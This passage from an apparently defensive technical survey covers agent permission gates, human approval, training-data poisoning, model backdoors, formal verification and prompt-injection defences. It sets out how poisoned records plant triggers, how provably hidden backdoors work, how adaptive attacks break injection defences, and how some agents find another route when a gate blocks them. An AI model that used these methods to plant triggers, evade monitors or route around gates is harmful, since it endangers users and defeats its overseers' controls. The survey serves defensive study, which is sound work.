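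*AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language in which people write rules for agents, and applies it to agents that run code, robots and self-driving software. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent starts a payment (trigger) and the amount exceeds a threshold (condition), the system asks the user (response). A rule can also have the agent re-examine its own action. The two responses look alike in the rule file, but re-examination leaves the decision to the network, so an analyst has to grade each rule by its response.

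### Rules that track earlier actions

Rules on arguments work well for a tool such as `send_email`, which has a recipient field. They are less useful for an agent with a command line, because a single script can read any file and contact any server.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to upload a status report but not to disclose a company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, which is harmless, then copies the inventory into the report file and runs the same upload command again, which discloses the inventory.

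Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests. It records the command's requests to the operating system and works out from them which files the command read, copied or sent. If the rules permit these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both. In the example, copying the inventory causes Tether to mark the report file as sensitive, so it blocks the second upload. To be cautious, Tether assumes that if a script reads one file and then writes to another, data moved between them.

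The rules are written in Lean, so the researchers could prove properties of the whole rule set. A language model drafted the proofs and Lean checked them. One of the seven results is that data marked secret never leaves the local machine. Unlike Alloy's bounded search, the proofs cover sequences of any length, but they assume that Tether identifies each command's effects correctly. In an early version, 40% of a red-team agent's attacks succeeded, partly because Tether did not recognise hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. A proof about the rules could not have revealed the hard-link problem, so the recording component needs its own tests.

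Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents to compare Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands. They tested Auto Mode with its default settings and with Tether's rules added to its instructions.

| | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
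| Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with the rules | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Adding the rules reduced Auto Mode's false alarms to below Tether's but also let more attacks through. Neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

The 100% figure covers only runs in which Tether can record and model every action. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a model to read the content. A malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit does not break any rule about where data may go. The researchers also refined the rules on runs from the benchmarks, so false alarms may be more common on new work. The agents in Ray's experiments responded to blocks by trying something else, which a recorded agent cannot do.

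Because attacks are rare, most blocks will be mistakes even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a gate with Tether's error rates blocks that run and about 47 harmless ones. Reviewers will find nothing wrong in 98% of the blocked runs, and may come to expect blocked runs to be harmless.

### Asking a person

All the systems that ask for approval rely on a person's judgment. Doshi and colleagues warn that too many requests lead to habituation and security fatigue, and observe that many developers let coding agents act with little oversight. They do not report how often people approve requests without reading them. Shi and colleagues avoid this question by assuming the worst case, a user who approves everything.

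The constraint "no payment above $500 without the user's approval" therefore has two parts. A gate can block any such payment until somebody presses the approval button. The second part, that this person has read the request, is only a goal until somebody measures it. A company could measure it by mixing in harmless test requests that staff ought to refuse, much as it might send them fake phishing emails. If staff approve 30 of 100 test requests, the measured error rate is 30%. The result would apply only to a similar workload, since people who see three requests a day may read them more carefully than people who see 80.

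Asking the user for approval less often should help. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's rule updates needed approval, because updates that narrow the agent's access to tools never need it. Doshi and colleagues likewise want to involve the user only when a decision could lead to a loss.

The gate should display the exact call, including the recipients and the text. In the calendar example, the user answered a question about moving the meeting that did not show the email the agent would send afterwards. The gate should also write the question, because an agent under an attacker's influence could describe forwarding the inbox as making a backup. The answer has to come through a channel that the agent cannot operate, because an agent that controls the user's browser can press an approval button on a web page. If nobody answers in time, the gate should refuse the call.

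### Broad tasks and coarse credentials

Narrow permissions suit agents that have narrow tasks. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job because it is hard to write precise requirements for an assistant that might do anything. If a user asks an agent to "deal with my inbox", nobody can list the right recipients in advance. Engineers can divide the work among several agents with few permissions each, or they can start with few permissions and let the user add more, but the second option brings back the problem of approvals.

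Blocking individual actions may also prevent an agent from doing much useful work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of agents that carry out transactions. A gate stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a safety violation. When the gate blocked one unsafe route, the agents found another. This evidence comes from a single study, and the review calls for independent replication.

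Writing the rules also takes effort. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop. Language models can speed up the drafting, but Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Models may translate permission rules more accurately, since these are usually simpler than planning problems, but someone still has to check that each rule matches the constraint it came from.

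A service's credentials often permit more than the policy allows. The calendar agent's policy allows changes to the times of one user's events, but the service may offer only a general permission to edit events, which also covers titles, descriptions and deletions. The gate can enforce the narrower policy if only the gate holds the credential and the agent can call only the gate's tools. If the agent can read the credential in a file, it can contact the calendar service directly and bypass the gate.

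For each tool, the analyst should record what the agent can do while the gate works and what an attacker could do with a stolen credential. With the calendar credential, an attacker could delete every event until the credential expires. A credential that lasts five minutes instead of a year gives the attacker much less time, and a separate account for the agent lets the operator revoke its access without locking out the user.

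## Controlling training data, retraining and model updates

A gate and a narrow credential limit the harm when an attacker fools an agent's model. But an attacker can also change the model itself by adding examples to its training data, publishing a model that the developers download, or replacing an update on its way to the device.

Suppose the developer of the insulin system retrains the dosing model every month on readings and doses that patients' phones upload. A loss scenario might run as follows:

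1. **Access.** The attacker opens several patient accounts.
2. **Corrupted element.** The accounts upload records in which the readings 101, 103, 107 and 101 come just before a dose of 4 units. The developer includes them in the next training run.
3. **Command.** The new model doses normally until it receives those four readings in that order. It then commands 4 units.
4. **Hazard.** The pump delivers insulin that the patient does not need.

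Researchers call the hidden behaviour a *backdoor*, the input that activates it a *trigger*, and the corruption of training data *poisoning*. The rate-of-change check accepts this trigger because no reading differs from the previous one by more than 6 mg/dL. The cap in the pump still limits the dose.

Two quite different constraints follow from the scenario:

> The training service shall use only records that the data team has approved.
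>
> The released model shall contain no hidden trigger.

A program can enforce the first, which concerns the process. The engineers really want the second, which concerns the result, but no known test can establish it for networks in general.

### Training as part of the control structure

To find process constraints, the analyst has to include the training process in the control structure. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 applications of STPA to systems with learned components and found only two that modelled development as well as operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers.

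Qi and colleagues applied DeepSTPA to a car's emergency brake, which is controlled by a neural network trained through reinforcement learning. One unsafe control action is a developer writing an incomplete reward function, which leaves out a goal the network should pursue. Another is choosing a wrong training setting. DeepSTPA also examines the network's individual layers, one of which may discard too much detail from the input. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSTPA takes more time than ordinary STPA.

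Their training-stage examples are developers' mistakes, and their remedies, such as more varied training data, are meant to improve performance. For STPA-Sec, the analyst can keep the same diagram and ask what an attacker could do at each arrow.

| Arrow in the diagram | What an attacker could do | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Phones to dataset | Upload poisoned records | The data service shall accept only a limited number of records from each registered meter |
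| Public website to training service | Publish a base model with a backdoor | The training service shall load only base models on an approved list |
| Evaluation to release | Swap the tested model for another | The release service shall release only the exact file that the evaluation team tested |
| Release to dosing service | Replace the update or reinstall an old one | The dosing service shall load only the current signed version |

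### Records, hashes and signatures

Most of these constraints depend on a *hash*, a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file gives a different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The data team can approve a batch of records and store its hash, along with the source of each record and the name of the person who added it. Before each run, the training service recalculates the hash and rejects the batch if it differs from the stored one.

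This prevents anyone from altering the data after approval, but it does not catch the poisoned insulin records, which were already in the batch when the team approved it. If an account later turns out to be false, engineers can use the list of sources to find every model trained on its records.

Signatures do a similar job for model files. The release service signs the hash of the finished model, and the dosing service loads only files with a valid signature. The signature should also cover the model's standing instructions and the program that prepares its inputs, because changing either can change the doses. The signature proves only where the file came from, so a downloaded model can have a valid signature from its publisher and still contain a backdoor.

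One employee with access to both the dataset and the signing key could still carry out the attack alone. Under *separation of duties*, the dosing service requires two signatures, for example one from the training team and one from the evaluation team. The teams keep their keys on separate machines. A program can check that both signatures are present, but not that the second signer examined anything. Two employees can also conspire.

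### From a new model to a release

Some controllers keep learning while they operate, as in the Neural Simplex design, so nobody can test in advance the model they will later run. A stricter constraint is that the dosing service shall run only the weights in the signed release, while new records wait for the next reviewed training run. The service can store the weights in read-only memory and check their hash. Under this constraint, the model adapts more slowly to its patients. Fixed weights are not enough for a language-model agent, because many agents save notes and read them in later sessions. The analyst has to treat those notes as untrusted input.

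Before release, the evaluation team tests the model on data the trainers have never seen, so they cannot have tuned the model to it. The test data should also come from a separate source, such as a clinic that supplies no training records. Otherwise the attacker's records may end up in both sets, and the test would score the backdoored model's dose of 4 units as correct.

Such a test measures ordinary accuracy and reveals little about triggers. If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, a test with 10,000 cases has about a 1% chance of including it, and an attacker can choose a rarer one.

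A staged release gives the new model to a small group first, which limits how many patients are exposed to faults that appear early. With 50,000 patients, the developer might start with 500 for two weeks. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 each week has only about a 10% chance of appearing in that trial. An attacker can also leave the trigger unused until everyone has the update.

Rollback returns the service to an earlier model after someone notices a problem. The developer has to keep the old model, its signature and a list of its training data, because the previous version may contain the same backdoor. If the false accounts began uploading in March, the June model is no safer than the July one. An attacker could also use rollback to reinstall an old model with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. The dosing service should therefore refuse older versions unless the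 release and evaluation teams have both signed a rollback order.

These constraints on files, signatures and versions can be enforced if the keys stay secret and the attacker does not control the checking programs. The test and the trial release can be made compulsory in the same way, but their results are only measurements of the model.

### How much poisoned data an attack needs

Process controls reduce an attacker's opportunities to add data, so it matters how many examples an attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study of this question by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary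 text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training, when they taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

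A constraint such as "poisoned data shall stay below 0.1% of the total" is therefore far too weak for a large model. Random inspection does not help much either. If documents average 1,000 words or word fragments, the largest training set holds about 260 million documents, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has roughly a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Limits on each contributor are more useful because they cap the number of examples rather than their share of the data. If poisoning the dosing model also took 250 records and the service accepted 20 per registered meter, the attacker would need 13 meters. That requirement would hinder an attacker but probably not stop one, and text from the public web has no equivalent registration on which to base a limit.

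The study is limited because gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and the largest model is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. In a separate experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

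Filters could catch documents full of gibberish, but poisoned data need not look suspicious. Souly and colleagues point to a method that makes a model learn responses to specific prompts that never appear in its training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers filtered the lists and trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too. The effect did not occur when the two models had different base models, so a dataset record should name the model that generated any synthetic text and that model's base model.

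### Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspecting a finished model can fail to reveal a backdoor, so inspection cannot reliably replace these controls. Their example is a bank that pays a contractor to train a classifier for loan applications.

In the first construction, the contractor adds a hidden check for a digital signature. A customer who has bought the secret changes a few minor digits of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to form a valid signature, and the classifier approves the loan. The bank can submit as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one that passes the hidden check. This works for any classifier if the tester can only query it.

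The second construction holds even if the bank has the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network. The contractor runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Distinguishing these from genuine random numbers would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. For one network type, the problem concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it is *sparse PCA*, the search for a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

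Both proofs assume that the attacker controls the training and that the tester has realistic computing power. They rule out a general test that clears any model from an untrusted supplier. They do not show that today's language models have backdoors, or that every backdoor is hard to find.

The second construction also suggests a process constraint that the training service shall take its random numbers from a source the trainer cannot influence. Goldwasser and colleagues propose that the customer supply them, or that several servers generate them jointly. Somebody still has to verify that the trainer used them, and the known methods for proving this require considerably more computation than the training itself.

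Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the earlier lattice-based backdoor gives its owner little advantage, because somebody without the secret can find inputs that fool the network at least as well. Their own backdoor does give an advantage, by letting the owner change an input greatly while barely changing the output, which could hide a dangerous object from a detector. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester could barely tell the altered network from an unaltered one.

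They need a network whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) starts from an existing model and hides a backdoor in its weights, again relying on the difficulty of sparse PCA to make detection hard.

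An attacker who can only poison training data cannot hide a trigger this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can learn the trigger rule from 250 labelled examples, a defender with 250 similar examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule either both succeeded or both stayed at chance.

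The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the proof does not cover how to find them. They may come from attacks by the company's own testers or from an incident. This is a good reason to keep logs of each model's inputs, since engineers could use them after a harmful dose to recover the rule and block it.

Engineers can sometimes weaken a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this works for tasks whose correct answers have a certain mathematical structure. Tasks such as diagnosing a patient or reading an email are unlikely to have that structure.

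### What detectors find in practice

The proofs do not rule out detectors that find ordinary backdoors. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

Three methods that search for a trigger by optimising the text of a prompt never found the planted one, only strings that made the model misbehave in general. A simpler method tries each string on a list and ranks the strings by how often they cause the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random vocabulary entries.

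That experiment shows that a defender can recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. An auditor could try every entry in a vocabulary of 100,000, but not all 10^15 sequences of three entries. Some triggers in the benchmark aren't fixed strings. One is a style of slang, and another is the name "Joe Biden" in a model whose poisoned examples contained only related phrases, such as "President Biden".

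Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though a model that many different strings can subvert is suspect. Other detectors look for unusual activity inside the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that these detectors may miss backdoors from pretraining if the backdoors work through the model's normal mechanisms. Researchers are also comparing models before and after fine-tuning, as in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). This requires the earlier model, which a developer who prepares for rollback will have kept.

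For the constraint "no hidden trigger", a company can therefore at best measure how often its checks miss one. It could have one team plant backdoors in copies of its model and count how many another team finds. If the second team finds 45 of 50, the miss rate is 10% for backdoors of that kind. Without such a trial, the company has no measured basis for claiming that the constraint is met, even if a scanner has reported nothing.

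### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a guarantee against poisoning that does not require anyone to recognise the poisoned data. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each example's contents determines its part, so adding or removing one example affects only one model.

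Suppose there are 50 models, and 35 vote to withhold a dose while 15 vote to give it. If a vote goes to the winner with a votes against b for the runner-up, the number of added or removed examples that cannot change the answer is

r = ⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The term t is 0 if a tie goes to the original answer and 1 if it goes to the other. With votes of 35 to 15, r is 10 in the first case and 9 in the second. In the worst case, ten poisoned examples turn ten models and produce a tie at 25 to 25.

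Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. The same vote therefore tolerates only five altered examples, or four if a tie goes to the other answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers inputs containing a trigger, provided the trigger would not work on models trained on clean data.

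The method has considerable drawbacks, because each model learns from a fraction of the data and every answer requires running all the models. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images.

| Models | Training images for each | Accuracy of the vote | Additions or removals tolerated on at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
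| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None, because fewer than half the answers were correct |

The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 89.0%, and the predictions for at least half of the test images tolerated 392 changed labels.

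To guarantee protection against 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agreed. Nobody is likely to train 500 large language models from scratch for this purpose. If the developer instead fine-tunes 50 copies of one downloaded model, voting among them protects only against poisoned fine-tuning data, because a backdoor in the downloaded model would be in all 50 copies.

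The guarantee assumes that a single bad example can give the attacker full control of one model's vote. Real attacks need more than one, so voting may protect a system against well over the guaranteed number of bad examples. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, found that voting cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

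They also extended the guarantee to text and to an agent's tool calls, including when an attacker changes up to 0.5% of the data. Their method can certify that the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output, which takes more poisoned data than changing the output in any way at all. Suppose 35 models vote to hold a payment, 15 vote to pay the usual account, and none vote to pay a new one. To make the new account win, the attacker must change at least 18 votes, so adding or removing 17 examples is not enough. Running many models for every word remains slow, which Ghitu and Wicker describe as an open problem.

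If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting with the most data-efficient models tolerates as much poisoned data as any defence can, up to a constant factor. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead tries to calculate how far poisoned data could shift the model that a given training algorithm produces.

### What regulators ask for

Medical-device rules are the clearest example of official control over retraining. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. Under FDA's final guidance for devices with AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can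 make those changes without a new application for each.

FDA's December 2024 version divided the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, write that a plan under the current guidance covers, among other things, keeping test data separate from training data, cybersecurity validation, monitoring and rollback criteria. These overlap with the process controls above, although the guidance is mainly about keeping a device safe and effective as its developers improve it.

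Other countries may follow. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finished *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) in August. It covers software in general and assumes that the device keeps its original intended use, as Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) points out. In the same month, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

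The security drawback of these plans is that the regulator reviews the procedure once and does not examine each retrained model, so poisoned records that pass the manufacturer's checks get no second review. The developer of the insulin system could commit in the plan to stricter checks: accept records only from registered meters, limit how many come from each meter, test on data from a separate clinic, and require two signatures on every release. A monthly update that skipped any of these would then fall outside the plan.

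## Constraints on the neural network's own behaviour

Controls on training establish which model a company released and who approved it, but not how the model behaves. Loss scenarios often call for constraints on that behaviour. An analyst who traces a collision to a printed pattern on a pedestrian's shirt will tend to write "the detector shall not be fooled by a printed patch". The equivalent for an office agent is "the agent shall ignore instructions in retrieved text". The network itself would have to enforce both constraints, so their grade depends on the evidence engineers can gather about the network.

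Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, analysed a language-processing system that reads managers' weekly reports and flags risks shared by several customers. They list what can enforce each constraint. Access controls and firewalls prevent disclosure of confidential reports, and they work whatever the model does. For false alarms and overlooked risks, they list tuning criteria, meaning error rates that the model has to reach. For the possibility that the model misses a whole category of important risks, they list oversight by the chief engineer's office. Tuning criteria can make a constraint measured, but oversight leaves it an aspiration unless the reviewers have some way to find the missing category.

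### Proving a property for every input in a region

Engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network f meets a constraint, rather than only test it. In *formal verification*, they specify a set of inputs X and a set of allowed outputs Y, and a solver tries to prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X. If the solver fails, it may return a counterexample, an input in X for which the output is outside Y.

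The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Guy Katz and colleagues used them in 2017 to demonstrate Reluplex, one of the first practical solvers. Each network has 300 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, that aircraft's direction and heading, and the two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, and the lowest score wins. One of the properties is roughly this:

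- **X:** The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast.
- **Y:** "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

A million test flights would sample X, whereas a proof covers all of it.

A solver calculates limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. For example, a toy network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and an output y = h₁ + h₂. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so simply adding these limits gives y ≤ 2. This bound is too loose because the two neurons cannot both reach 1 for the same x.

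Straight-line limits depend on x. Over this range, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives y ≤ 1, which completes the proof. When straight-line limits are also too loose, the solver *branches* by treating positive and negative x as separate cases. In each case, one neuron outputs zero and the other outputs the absolute value of x, so the limits become exact.

The number of cases can double with every neuron that needs a split. The basic problem for networks of this kind is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. One benchmark in the annual solver competition turns each logic puzzle into a network with one hidden layer that can produce a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle too.

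Many practical instances are much easier than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for ACAS Xu problems that sometimes took early solvers days.

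The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its test problems change only a single pixel. The benchmark for transformers, the design behind language models, uses two deliberately shallow and narrow networks with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters, the size of some of the judges Ray tested, is about 90,000 times larger than the bigger of the two.

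If a proof succeeds, the constraint can be enforced without a gate, because no input in X can produce a forbidden output. The proof applies only to the weights the solver analysed, so retraining invalidates it. It also assumes that the inputs are accurate. If an attacker makes an aircraft 1,600 feet away appear to be 5,000 feet away, the input falls outside X, and the network may output "no conflict" without violating the property.

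Solvers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The number of such results ranged from one for the winner to 955 for an early prototype. Rounding also causes problems, because many solvers reason about exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for solvers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

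### Small changes to a known image

For an image classifier, engineers usually build X around a photograph whose correct label they know. X contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the photograph's by at most a small amount ε, and Y requires every image in X to get the same label. This property is called *local robustness*.

One benchmark contains networks trained specifically to make such proofs easier. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, one of them labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% of test images α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 would alter the correct label. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps, still hardly noticeable to a person, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label would withstand such changes for 35.5%.

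*Randomised smoothing* gives a similar guarantee for networks of any size, because it doesn't analyse the weights. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, has the network classify each copy, and outputs the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The system's answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

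R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. In practice the system estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

Here, unusually, a mechanism around the network enforces a constraint on classification, and it would work for any network. However, it guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the network mislabels the original photograph, the vote may certify the wrong label with a large radius.

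The radius is also much smaller than the change a patch makes. R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 0.0017 to each, less than half a brightness step. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of the image and contains 7,500 values. If it changes each of them by 0.5, the distance is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, nearly 70 times the radius. More samples won't close that gap, because even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 1.9.

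Engineers can choose a region that fits patches better. Levine and Feizi, who devised the vote among separately trained models, published such a method in 2020. The network classifies each narrow vertical strip of the image separately, and each strip's label counts as one vote. With 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, a patch 42 pixels wide can touch at most 42 + 20 − 1 = 61 of them. If the winning label leads by more than 122 votes, no patch of that width can change the result. The network loses accuracy because each strip shows so little of the image. An attacker can also use a wider patch or two patches, which this guarantee does not cover.

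Sentences have no obvious measure of distance between them. "Pay the invoice" and "do not pay the invoice" differ by two words but mean opposite things, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

### No formula for a pedestrian

The ACAS Xu property could be written down because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody has a formula that identifies which of all possible sets of 150,528 pixel values show a pedestrian. Without such a formula, an engineer cannot formally state the property "the detector reports every pedestrian", and a faster solver would not solve this *specification problem*.

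The competition's benchmarks contain several ways around it. Local robustness starts from photographs that people have labelled, so a proof covers only the neighbourhood of those photographs. Another benchmark allows for camera movement, which is closer to what a robot experiences, but its proofs cover only shifts on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more ambitious benchmark joins two networks. The first generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and the second estimates the distance from that picture. The solver tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The combined network has only five inputs, so the problem is manageable. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and these are unlikely to include pictures with an attacker's patch.

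For text, the safeNLP benchmark starts with a sentence, such as one asking whether the user is talking to a machine. Software generates variations of the sentence and converts each into a list of 30 numbers. The solver then checks every point in the smallest box that contains all these lists. The box may leave out rephrasings that the software didn't generate, and it may include sentences with a different meaning.

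"Malicious instruction" is harder to define than "pedestrian", because the same words can be a normal request from the user or an attack hidden in a tool's output, as in Ray's paired tool calls. An analyst can quickly tell from a constraint's wording what a proof could cover. A proof may be possible if the constraint mentions only quantities the system measures, but if it uses a word such as "pedestrian", "private" or "malicious", a proof can cover only a substitute that somebody has chosen.

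### Training on attacks

When no proof is available, developers usually try to make the network more resistant by training it on attacks. In its mathematical form, *adversarial training* looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where x is a training input, y its correct label, δ a change the attacker may make, Δ the set of permitted changes and L the size of the network's error. For each example, the software first searches for the most damaging permitted change, then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error. It repeats the search throughout training, so the attacks keep pace with the network.

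The network becomes resistant, at best, to the changes in Δ. A detector trained on small changes to every pixel may still fail on an adversarial patch. For language models, developers have often trained on a fixed set of known attacks instead of running the inner search.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how well this and other defences resist attack. They chose 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and adapted their attacks to each one. The attacking software proposed a text, observed the result and used it to improve the next attempt.

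| Type of defence | Example | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

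MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a standard set of fixed attacks, and the two prompt defences let through as little as 1%. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared the participants with attack software, the software succeeded in 69% and the participants in all of them.

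Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attackers' computing power, and gave the attack software the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not get. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. All 12 defences depend at some point on how a model reacts to the attacker's text, so the results do not apply to a gate that compares a payment with a cap.

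### The 2026 figures

Developers have since brought the search for attacks back into training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned through self-play to attack other models, so that OpenAI can find and fix weaknesses before release. It also reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests now reveal little.

In October 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for two new models. According to 鲍's Chinese news article on the report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80% for resisting instructions hidden in outside content. Their failure rates in these tests, which used GPT-Red's methods, were therefore about 3% and 4%.

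In a June 2026 safety report, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the report, puts the success rate of adaptive attacks on coding tasks at 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

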